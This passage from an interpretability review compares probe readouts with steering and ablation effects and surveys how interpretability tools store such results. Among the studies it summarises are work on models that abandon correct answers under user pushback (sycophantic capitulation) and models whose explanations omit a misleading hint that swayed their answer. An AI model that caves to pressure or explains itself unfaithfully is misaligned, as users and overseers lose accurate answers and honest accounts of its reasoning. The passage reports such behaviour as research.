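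The abstract compares "up to 27%" for shared features with 6% for features that rank high only for the probe. The 27% comes from removing 54 shared features. When each set has 16 features, the ratio is about two to one. That ratio shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other.

The probe's direction still matters to the model, since removing all of it flipped 18.1% of answers. The shortcut fails because alignment doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 that fires at a strength of 0.1 would contribute 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 that fires at 5 would contribute 1.5. Ablating a feature removes only what it contributes, so the second is the better candidate. The selection method in the top row of the table takes firing strength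 into account, and only three of the 16 features it selects are also in the best-aligned set.

In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest. The features' effects were also not additive. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect.

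These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE, and they depend on a well-defined probe. Tiwari and colleagues rejected a logistic regression probe because its most heavily weighted features changed with a training setting, even though its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), two probes with perfect validation accuracy had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new trials.

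### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

People who steer a model often choose the layer where a probe works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this choice on three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions at every layer. They also added emotion directions at one layer at a time and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the text the model wrote.

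| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Before running the comparison, Wang and colleagues decided to call probe accuracy and steering effectiveness dissociated if they peaked at least five layers apart or if their correlation was below 0.30. In all three models the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was never below 0.30. Probe accuracy therefore carries some information about where steering works, even though the layer where it peaks is a bad place to steer.

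In Qwen, adding the "joy" direction at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, and so did a random direction of the same size. Adding the "joy" direction at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold gap therefore compares an intervention at four layers with an intervention at one. Adding the direction at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Neither ratio is precise, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero.

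Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. In Qwen, the logit lens first places the emotion word among the 50 most likely tokens at about layer 23. By layer 27 the emotion is easy to read, but no later layers remain to act on a change. Their formula based on this idea multiplies readability by the number of layers left. With two thresholds fitted to each model, it predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen and to within one layer in Phi-4, but it missed by nine layers in MiniCPM. Steering four layers at once also had no clear effect in MiniCPM, so its "best" layer may only have had the largest of several very small effects.

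Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, ran a similar comparison on speech recognisers, which make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They trained probes to predict a speaker's sex, age or accent from each layer. They then shifted the activations of the group with more errors towards those of the group with fewer, and measured the word error rate.

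In the speech recogniser Whisper, the rank correlation (Spearman) between a layer's probe accuracy and its steering benefit was .0041 for the speaker's sex. The probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in another recogniser, HuBERT, the correlation was .6430 and the best layers were adjacent, 13 and 12. Someone who had run only the HuBERT experiment could reasonably have recommended using probes to choose which layer to steer.

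Interventions that changed a probe's classifications did not necessarily reduce recognition errors. In a third recogniser, Wav2Vec2, one intervention raised the share of male speakers' clips that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%. The word error rate rose from 36.76% to 36.88%, a change within the noise. The largest improvement among 22 follow-up runs was 0.68 percentage points, on only 36 clips, and the probe reclassified fewer than half of the clips in that run.

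These experiments are a harder test of probes than the emotion study, in which Wang and colleagues measured whether adding joy produces joy. Bourrel and colleagues trained a probe on the speaker's sex but measured the recogniser's errors, and a recogniser could represent sex well without that causing its mistakes. Bourrel and colleagues also picked the 22 runs after a wide search, so even the improvements may partly reflect luck.

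### When readouts predict effects

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) makes the best case for using readouts to predict effects. His readout is also the logit lens, but applied to the residual stream itself. At each layer, he applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, as if the network ended there, and recorded how often the top token was the correct answer. To measure the effect, he took the average activation on prompts with a chosen answer and subtracted the average on other prompts. He then added this difference to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

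One experiment used sets of prompts for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and a consistent format. A concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect at any layer, with Spearman correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. An earlier comparison, in which the number of possible answers and the prompt format varied, had found a correlation of only 0.18. A dataset that combines effects from differently built tasks could hide a real relationship in the same way.

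Some of the high correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed above 0.8 in three others.

Billa also compared the layers of Gemma-2-2B on five broader tasks. Both measurements rise in later layers, so depth alone could produce a correlation. He therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the association left after removing the linear trend with layer number.

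| Task | Spearman correlation across layers | Partial correlation, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|
| Word transformation | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sequences | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Analogies | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Geography | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| All five together | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The partial correlations use actual values instead of ranks, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but the relationship clearly holds in most tasks. The exception is geography, where the partial correlation was not statistically significant and steering at the layer with the best readout achieved only 0.1% of the best possible effect. In each of the other four tasks, steering at the best-readout layer achieved at least 99.7%. The evidence is weaker than the p-values imply because neighbouring layers are not independent data points. The steering directions for word transformation and analogies also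 came from only four and three prompts with the chosen answer, respectively.

A trained probe did not work as a predictor. Logistic regression classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect at all. Billa's explanation is that logit-lens accuracy depends on the same calculation that turns a steered activation into an answer. If C stands for the final normalisation and unembedding, then adding a direction d to an activation h gives roughly

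C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering raises the chosen answer if C(d) gives that answer a high score, which a trained probe's accuracy does not measure.

The logit lens is an unusual readout. It doesn't alter the run, but it uses the model's own output weights as its decoder, which brings it close to a derived attribution. It should work best for single-token answers near the end of the network, which is the case Billa tested. Extending the result to something like the tone of a paragraph would be risky.

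Even for single tokens, the readout can contain information when there is no room for an effect. For one gender concept, logit-lens accuracy was 0.50 and steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. The direction was right, but the probability was already about 0.4 before steering.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, suggest a simpler rule, that removing a direction affects a behaviour only if the direction decodes that behaviour well. They asked models trivia questions, objected to correct answers, and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong one. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between giving in and holding firm on the same question. They tested how well this direction separated the two outcomes on held-out questions, with a minimum AUROC of 0.70 set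 in advance. Then they removed the direction from every layer in three of the models.

| Model | AUROC | Change in the rate of giving in, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the best-decoded direction had a clear effect, cutting the rate of giving in by about a quarter. All three directions had passed a test with shuffled labels, so statistical significance would not have distinguished this direction from the other two.

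Three data points, each from a different model, are weak evidence for a rule. The models differ in size and training as well as in AUROC. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes −4.8, so the experiment on that model does not rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the smaller Qwen as their negative control, but they report no ablation of a random direction in the larger one. Qwen2.5-14B, whose AUROC is 0.720, would be a useful fourth point. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that removing its direction will have no effect, but they have not yet tested this.

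In these studies, the readouts that predict better include something the intervention's effect depends on. The logit lens includes the path to the output, and selecting components by contribution, as Tiwari and colleagues did, includes the amount that ablation will remove. Probe accuracy alone includes neither, though it may still be a decent guide within one model and task, as it was for age in HuBERT. Checking whether it is requires running some of the interventions.

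### A signal that flags errors but does not fix them

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, asked whether steering with such signals could prevent one kind of error on medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question that it gets right in at least six of ten attempts, and Liu calls these errors "overthinking".

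A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing the more common kind of error gives 66.7%. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 62.3%. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, at 81.5%. Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layers and strength, but none reliably improved accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a bug is unlikely to explain the failure.

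The overthinking direction affects the model's answers, although the attempt to use it to correct them failed, so it would be wrong to record this result as "no causal effect". In the conditions that Liu examined in full, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but the changes did more harm than good or roughly cancelled out. Projecting the direction out of the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while projecting out ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points.

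Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps heavily with one that separates correct answers from incorrect ones in general, so pushing on it disturbs reasoning the model needs. Liu also leaves open the possibility that the direction is a necessary part of correct reasoning. The result also fits Billa's account, since logit-lens accuracy for overthinking was 58.6%, far below the trained probe's 81.5%.

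A probe for correctness was useful without any steering. When Liu kept only the 60% of test answers that the probe scored as most reliable, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

### Patterns that also appear in control models

An impressive readout can also be a false positive, meaning it would have appeared even without the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in latent reasoning models, which use a vector from one step as the input to the next instead of writing out their reasoning. Researchers call each such vector a latent thought.

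Earlier work had found suggestive patterns in the thoughts. When a model called Coconut had to find a path through a graph, the probabilities spread over the reachable nodes and then concentrated on those leading to the target, much like a breadth-first search. When another model, CODI, solved arithmetic problems, its thoughts decoded to intermediate results, as if it were using a scratchpad.

Aswal and colleagues trained matched controls from the same starting model, GPT-2 small. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned pause tokens in place of thoughts, so no vector was fed back. It reproduced the search pattern, and on arithmetic its pause positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, which reversed the search pattern. The feedback loop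 therefore can't be producing these patterns.

They also removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

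Coconut shows the search pattern on the graph task, but removing its thoughts there barely lowers performance. On arithmetic, the control with pause tokens has more decodable intermediate results than CODI, but it loses 5 points without them, while CODI loses 16.

The mixed-up version of Coconut did better at arithmetic without its thoughts. Yet when Aswal and colleagues ran it on a different problem and patched in all the thoughts from the original one, its output moved strongly back towards the original answer. Removing the thoughts tests whether the model can do the task without them, while patching tests whether they influence the answer when present. Both results would occur if the thoughts influenced the answer but made it worse.

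Aswal and colleagues connect their findings to the "dead salmon" problem, named after a neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and saw apparent brain activity because they had not corrected for testing thousands of locations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs, attribution methods and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

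The activations of an untrained network with random weights still depend on its input, so a probe can often recover a property of the text from them. If a probe reaches 0.90 accuracy on a trained model and the same probe reaches 0.88 on a random one, the 0.90 is not evidence that training put the property in the activations, though the trained model may still use it.

How much of a pattern remains depends on the control. Aswal and colleagues write that the reasoning patterns appear even in untrained models given forced thought positions, but ordinary GPT-2 without training on the tasks showed almost none of them in either case study. Most of the support for their argument comes from the controls trained on the same tasks.

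### Interventions need controls too

The warning about causal analyses matters because researchers who distrust a probe usually turn to an intervention to settle the question. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a convincing intervention can still mislead.

Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, a sentence saying that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned the hint when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the explanation still draws on the model's internal representation of the hint, or the model invents a justification from the answer alone.

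In the strongest case, a direction recovered which option the hint had named, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Intervening on it produced the study's largest effect of the hint on the explanation. In all three repetitions, this effect clearly exceeded that of a random direction with matched geometry. Many papers would have reported this as a causal representation of the hint without further tests.

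He then repeated the entire fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so the resulting direction could not represent which option the hint had named. Intervening on that direction with edits of similar size reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from something the fitting procedure picks up at that point in the network regardless of the labels.

Eftekharizadeh's rule is to report only the excess over such a control:

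specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Δ(I_C) is the effect of intervening on the direction for the variable C, and Δ(I_0) is the effect of the matched control. With Δ(I_C) set to 1, using the scrambled direction as the control leaves an excess of 0.24 to 0.39. He concludes that this experiment did not establish that the explanation uses the hint. He does not conclude that the explanation ignores the hint, since the information could travel by a route he did not test.

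Patching needs a corresponding control. Copying activations from a run with one hint into the explanation may change the output, but copying them from a run with a different hint may change it too. Only the difference between the two effects depends on which hint the run contained. Components found by ablation need to be compared with others of the same type and in the same layer that matter equally for producing text in general.

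By this standard, a random control can be too weak. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing random features barely changed the model's output probabilities, probably because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing them has no effect. Their comparison with features that rank high only for the probe is more informative, because those features make up more of the activation but flip fewer answers. Liu's random erasures show that the damage was specific to the overthinking direction, but showing that it was specific to overthinking itself would require a comparison with a direction fitted to scrambled labels. Bourrel and colleagues did not systematically test placebo directions, and they list shuffled-label directions among the tests that future work should include.

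A control can also fail because its edits are the wrong size. When an intervention removes a direction, the size of the edit depends on how much of that direction each activation contains. Scaling two directions to the same length therefore doesn't ensure that the interventions are equally strong, though researchers often assume it does, so Eftekharizadeh measured the edits that each intervention made. In a fourth model, one test of whether the explanation uses the hint did pass the scrambled-label control, but the real and scrambled directions had produced edits of different sizes. He reports the pass together with this difference, which could explain it.

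## How existing datasets and tools store the two

Researchers can explain in a paper how they obtained each readout and effect, but someone who later downloads the numbers gets only the fields in the file. Other researchers reuse the output of Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer, SAEBench, Delphi and MIB, yet none of these five tools has a field that classifies a value as an observational readout, a derived attribution or an interventional effect. Several do record the procedure behind a value, so a reader who knows how that procedure works can classify the value.

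### Feature records on Neuronpedia

According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, as of late 2026, the site is both a public database and a set of tools for experiments. The database holds features, activations, explanations and attribution graphs, which are mostly readouts and derived attributions. Users run interventions with the tools.

The Neuronpedia page for feature 82294 in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B gives the label "references to API endpoints and related programming elements". It also lists the labelling method, "oai_token-act-pair", the model that wrote the label, GPT-4o mini, the text collection, and the number of prompts (24,576, of 128 tokens each). An informed reader can infer that GPT-4o mini wrote the label after seeing tokens paired with activations, so the label describes when the feature fires.

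The page's other fields have no such note. The "Positive Logits" field lists tokens with small numbers, such as "toJson" at 0.06. These usually come from the logit lens, like Arad and colleagues' token lists, which makes them derived attributions. But the heading would fit equally well on a list of tokens that became more likely when someone steered the feature. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, readers can hover over a question mark to see what each part of the dashboard means, and click on an explanation score to see how the scoring worked.

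A hover text is easy to lose when the data move elsewhere. Neuronpedia publishes a schema, a formal list of permitted fields, for people who upload their own feature details. It has four:

- the feature's index
- example texts with an activation for each token
- the top output tokens
- the bottom output tokens

Only the index and the examples are required. The schema stores the output tokens as strings and omits even the 0.06, so a reader can't tell a token the feature barely promotes from one it promotes strongly.

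Steering results are harder to find. Version 1.2.0 of the Neuronpedia Python library lets a user upload a steering vector with a label, a layer, a position within the layer and a default strength. In the documentation's example, the label is "dinosaurs" and the default strength is 44. The user then asks the steered model for a one-sentence story and gets back one about the last dinosaur, with a link for sharing it. The vector's record therefore includes a setting for an intervention but no measured effect, and a reader could mistake the 44 for a measurement.

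Neuronpedia saves steering runs, mainly so that it can show them again without using the GPU. According to Neuronpedia, other people can't browse these runs unless the user shares the link. Its *API and Exports* page offers public access to features, explanations and activations, with bulk downloads for some SAEs. Someone who builds a dataset from these sources will get many readouts but few, if any, of users' interventions.

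### Links and nodes in an attribution graph

Neuronpedia also hosts attribution graphs, the diagrams of feature-to-feature connections that come from a substitute model. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* contains the full schema for these files, which was at version 1.0.0 in July 2026. Here are one node and one link, put together from the schema's example values with the decimals shortened:

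```json
{"node_id": "0_253_1", "feature": 253, "layer": "0", "ctx_idx": 1,
 "feature_type": "cross layer transcoder", "jsNodeId": "0_253-0",
 "clerp": "my label for this feature",
 "influence": 0.483, "activation": 9.449}

{"source": "E_2_0", "target": "0_253_1", "weight": 12.964}
```

The link runs from an input token to feature 253 in layer 0, at the second token position (counting starts at zero). The schema defines only source, target and weight for a link, and requires all three. The weight is the edge value A(s→t), a derived attribution from the substitute model. No field records the method, the units or whether anyone tested the link in the original model.

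For nodes, "influence" and "activation" are both optional numbers. The activation is read out from the prompt, while the influence is calculated over the whole graph. The schema describes influence as a field for pruning, or hiding the less important nodes, but files that follow the schema don't include its field descriptions.

Optional fields let an uploader record the name and version of the software that generated a graph, links to the transcoders, and the settings for generation and pruning. The required metadata are a short name for the graph, a model identifier, and the prompt as both text and tokens. A valid file can therefore leave out everything about how the weights were made.

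The node type is required and more informative. One example value, "mlp reconstruction error", marks the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. A reader who sees much of a graph running through error nodes knows that the transcoder has missed something. This value is the closest the schema comes to a warning about evidence, but it concerns how well the transcoder fits and doesn't record what type of evidence supports the links.

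### What "influence" is computed from

The influence values come from circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, built to implement the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. The library starts from the table of link weights and works out influence in three steps:

1. Ignore the sign of every weight, and divide each one by the total going into its target. Each node's inputs then add up to 1.
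2. For every path from a node to an output token, multiply the shares along the path. Add up the results for all the paths.
3. Average over the output tokens, giving more weight to those the model thinks more likely.

If A is the matrix of shares from step 1, step 2 is the sum A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The calculation does not remove any nodes. Influence measures how much of the graph's traffic passes through a node on its way to the output. Because step 1 discards the signs, opposing contributions add up when they should cancel.

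Suppose features P, Q and R feed one output logit with weights of +2, −2 and +1, and feature S is the only input to P and Q. By absolute weight, the shares of P, Q and R in the logit's input are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so S has an influence of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But ablating S switches off both P and Q, and their effects on the logit cancel.

| Feature | Influence | Value stored in the file | Change in the logit after ablation |
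|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0 |
| P | 0.4 | 0.67 | −2 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.89 | +2 |
| R | 0.2 | 1.00 | −1 |

The feature with the most influence has no effect on the logit when removed. Removing R does have an effect, but R would not appear in the graph that circuit-tracer exports at its default settings. According to Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* documentation for version 0.5.0, the software keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% of the total influence. S, P and Q already account for 89%.

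The third column is also easy to misread. Circuit-tracer writes a running total to the "influence" field. It sorts the nodes from most to least influential, adds up their scores, and stores the share reached at each node. This lets a viewer with a pruning slider hide every node above the chosen threshold, but it also means that a low number marks an important node. Sorting the column from high to low therefore puts the least influential features that survived pruning at the top.

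Readers could easily read either version of influence as a measured effect, because the word "influence" suggests causation and Hanna and colleagues call the link weights "direct effects". That name is fair within the substitute model, where attention patterns and scale factors stay fixed, but a reader may not know about those conditions.

Older circuits make the confusion more likely. As Hanna and colleagues explain, a node's weight in an earlier kind of feature circuit was the change in performance from setting that feature to zero. Some researchers measured this by ablating each feature, and others estimated it from gradients. A column called "node weight" could contain an interventional effect, an estimate of one, or a share of traffic in a graph, depending on which software produced it.

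### Where the validating interventions go

circuit-tracer does support interventions, through a separate function. The user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and a new value, and gets back the model's new logits and the new feature activations. The graph stays as it was.

In an example from Hanna and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its attribution graph contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". To test whether the model uses these features, Hanna and colleagues multiplied them by −4 and set features for California to ten times the value they had in a graph about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

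This result, shown in a bar chart in the paper, is good evidence that the graph captures something real. The link to the graph on Neuronpedia contains the selected nodes and the names of the groups, such as "Texas" and "capital", but nothing about the intervention. Even the prompt is uncertain, because its wording differs between the body of the paper and the bar chart. Storing the result with its own prompt field would have avoided that.

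According to Neuronpedia, users have also been able to steer nodes and groups of nodes from the graph page since August 2025. The schema has no place for the results, so a graph whose predictions held up in a dozen interventions, one whose prediction failed, and one that nobody has tested can all have identical files.

There is no technical obstacle to adding such a field. In 2026 Neuronpedia began to support graphs with a new type of node for attention, and the schema now has fields for what contributes to an attention score, which are also attributions. The schema also permits extra fields, so an uploader could add "evidence_type" to every link today and the file would still pass validation, but other people's software wouldn't read it.

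### SAEBench

The graph schema has fields for readouts and derived attributions but none for interventional effects. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing whole SAEs, stores readouts and interventional effects side by side. Its eight metrics differ in what they do to the model.

Three readouts are observational. **Sparse probing** picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a probe on them. **Automated interpretability** tests whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it. **Feature absorption** checks for cases where a feature fails to fire because another feature fires instead, as when a feature for words starting with S misses a few of those words.

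Another three come from interventions on the model. **Loss recovered** replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. **RAVEL** transfers feature values from one entity to another and checks whether only the intended fact changes. For instance, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. **Unlearning** sets biology-related features to negative values whenever they fire, then measures whether the model gets worse at hazardous biology questions while keeping its other knowledge.

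The remaining two are hard to classify. **Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one trained to identify professions that also relies on gender. It sets the SAE's gender features to zero and measures whether the probe improves. **Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) ablates the features for one class and checks that only the probe for that class loses accuracy. Both tests ablate features, but they measure a probe's accuracy on the edited activations. Neither needs to run the language model, which Karvonen and colleagues list as an advantage. A high score means that the features contain the information the probe was using. The language model may not use that information, as with feature A in the toy network, so a dataset shouldn't group these scores with effects on the model's output.

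SCR and TPP also have a reliability problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked how much SAEBench's metrics vary between random seeds, whether they track the truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they distinguish different stages of training. SCR and TPP failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and the paper recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. The most reliable metric was a variant of sparse probing, which is a readout. A reliability rating therefore could not replace an evidence type, because a readout can be highly repeatable without measuring any effect.

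SAEBench's files are more informative than Neuronpedia's graphs. Each result starts with the name of the evaluation, such as "sparse_probing", then lists the settings, including the random seed and the datasets. According to the documentation for *SAE Bench* version 0.6.0, every evaluation has its own output schema, and results go into a folder named after the test. Neuronpedia's *sae-evals*, a public collection of results from early 2025, is organized the same way, with folders for absorption, core, SCR, sparse probing, TPP and unlearning.

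A reader who knows the tests can tell the evidence type from these folder names, except for "core". That evaluation combines loss recovered, which requires an intervention, with L0, a readout of the average number of features active at once. The names also help only while the files stay in their folders. Karvonen and colleagues group the metrics by what they are meant to test. Their "feature disentanglement" group, for example, includes unlearning, SCR and TPP.

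### Delphi's explanation scores

Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, writes and scores explanations of features. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, calls it the current standard for labelling SAE features. The paper behind Delphi, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), introduced five ways to score an explanation.

Detection is a readout. In EleutherAI's version, a language model receives a feature's explanation and several texts, and has to identify which texts activate the feature. Fuzzing is similar, except that certain tokens are marked and the model classifies whether the marks are in the right places.

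Intervention scoring evaluates explanations of a feature's effects. Someone steers the feature, and a language model proposes an explanation of what changed in the output. The score is high if a scoring model rates this explanation a better match for the steered text than for ordinary text. The 2025 paper found that this method can explain features that the activation-based methods miss, such as those that reliably promote certain words even though the texts that activate them most have nothing obvious in common.

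Delphi has separate names for scoring what activates a feature and scoring what the feature does, and it writes the scores to a folder named after the scorer. But even an intervention score measures how recognisable an effect is, not how large it is, so a feature that drastically changes the output in a confusing way could score badly.

Many users will have only the readout, because the standard command in the *Automated Interpretability* package, Delphi's current release, runs detection alone, and the scripts for the paper's experiments are on a separate legacy branch. If someone copies the resulting numbers into a column called "score", the column won't show which test they came from.

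This could affect how people judge explanations. The LessWrong post reports that human experts, who could steer features as well as read texts, wrote explanations that scored 58%, compared with 84% for Delphi's. If the scoring tested only whether an explanation predicts activations, anything the experts learned from steering would not have raised their score.

### Importance scores in MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, takes a different approach, because it tests every submission with interventions. In its circuit track, researchers submit the nodes or links that they think are responsible for a behaviour. MIB keeps those parts of the model running normally, patches the rest with activations from another prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

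faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is performance on the task, measured with only the circuit intact, with everything patched, and with nothing patched. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 4 logits and has no preference once everything is patched. A circuit that preserves a preference of 3 logits has a faithfulness of 0.75. MIB repeats this for circuits of several sizes and combines the results. It also includes one model with a known circuit, so researchers can compare a submitted circuit with the correct one.

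A MIB leaderboard score is therefore an interventional result for a set of components. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, a competition built on MIB, accepts either one file with an importance score for every node or link, or nine files listing the parts of circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the links. The submitted importance scores, however, are plain numbers that can come from activation patching, gradients or a trained mask.

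In MIB's comparison, a refined form of attribution patching beat most other methods. Its scores are derived attributions, and their success in a causal test is evidence that the high-scoring links work as a group. Passing the test doesn't make each link's score a measured effect, because a circuit can pass with a few useless links in it. A researcher who takes an importance of 0.8 from a file of these scores would need the accompanying paper to find out whether anyone had patched that link by itself.

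### The formats compared

| Tool | Field | Evidence type | Does the format state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia features | Example texts, activations | Observational readout | No, though feature pages can name the text collection |
| Neuronpedia features | Top and bottom logits | Derived attribution | No |
| Neuronpedia features | Explanation | Text label, usually based on readouts | Partly: feature pages can give the method and model |
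| Neuronpedia steering | Steered text | Output of an intervention, with no effect size | Yes, the response marks it as steered |
| Neuronpedia graphs | Node "activation" | Observational readout | Only through the field's name |
| Neuronpedia graphs | Node "influence" | Derived attribution | No |
| Neuronpedia graphs | Link "weight" | Derived attribution | No |
| SAEBench | Sparse probing, automated interpretability, absorption | Observational readout | Only through the test's name |
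| SAEBench | Loss recovered, RAVEL, unlearning | Interventional effect | Only through the test's name |
| SAEBench | SCR, TPP | Ablation scored on a probe | Only through the test's name |
| Delphi | Detection and fuzzing scores | Observational readout | Only through the scorer's name |
| Delphi | Intervention score | Based on an intervention | Yes, in the scorer's name |
| MIB | Submitted importance scores | Depends on the method | No |
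| MIB | Faithfulness | Interventional effect on a whole circuit | Through the benchmark's definition |

Delphi's "intervention" scorer and Neuronpedia's "STEERED" heading come closest to an evidence label, because both identify the intervention in words a newcomer would understand. SAEBench's names are precise but require background knowledge, and a newcomer would probably misinterpret "targeted probe perturbation".

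### Caveats that stay behind on the web page

People who publish these data often explain their limits well. In a 2025 overview of circuit research published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that attribution graphs offer "circuit hypotheses", which researchers can then test with interventions. They also warn that each graph describes a single prompt and that error nodes sometimes hide the important circuits. The site's graph files have no field for any of this information.

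Dataset cards, the introductory pages on the hosting site Hugging Face, have the same weakness. The card for *SNIP Scope*, an SAE for a tiny language model, describes each feature's top tokens as "descriptive clues, not proof" that the feature represents one human concept. *SNIP Scope* also deliberately leaves its features unlabeled, which is a stronger safeguard because there is no label to copy. But the warning is on the card, so anyone who copies just the top tokens into a larger collection leaves it behind. The warning also covers what the features represent but not what they do.

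Other researchers reuse the data. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* selects nodes from Neuronpedia graphs by cumulative influence, a number obtained without intervening on the model, then groups them into a simplified diagram to support "interpretable causal analysis".

*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* took 99 graphs from the site, the largest with 31,265 links, and counted how often each possible pattern of three connected nodes appeared. The post explains that the graphs come from a model with substituted parts. It compares each graph with 1,000 randomly rewired versions, a sensible control for the graph's shape. It describes a link's weight as how strongly one feature's activation influences another's. That may be right for some links, but the files don't record which ones anyone has tested.

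## What goes wrong when the two are pooled

A researcher who wants one list of important features from files like these has to combine the columns, and the simplest way is to average them.

### Averaging an accuracy and an effect

An average is useful when the numbers in it are noisy measurements of the same quantity. If someone measures a feature's steering effect ten times, the mean will usually be closer to the true effect than a single measurement. Probe accuracy and steering effect are different quantities, so there is no true value for their mean to estimate. This is why averaging ranked the imagined "deception" feature above one with twenty times its steering effect.

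Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the rescaled values depend on which other features are in the file. Suppose feature P has an accuracy of 0.90 and an effect of 0.10, while feature Q has 0.70 and 0.30. If the accuracies in the file range from 0.50 to 1.00 and the effects from 0 to 0.40, P averages 0.525 after rescaling and Q averages 0.575. If someone then adds a feature with an effect of 0.80, P drops to 0.46 and Q to 0.39, so P now ranks above Q although their own measurements haven't changed.

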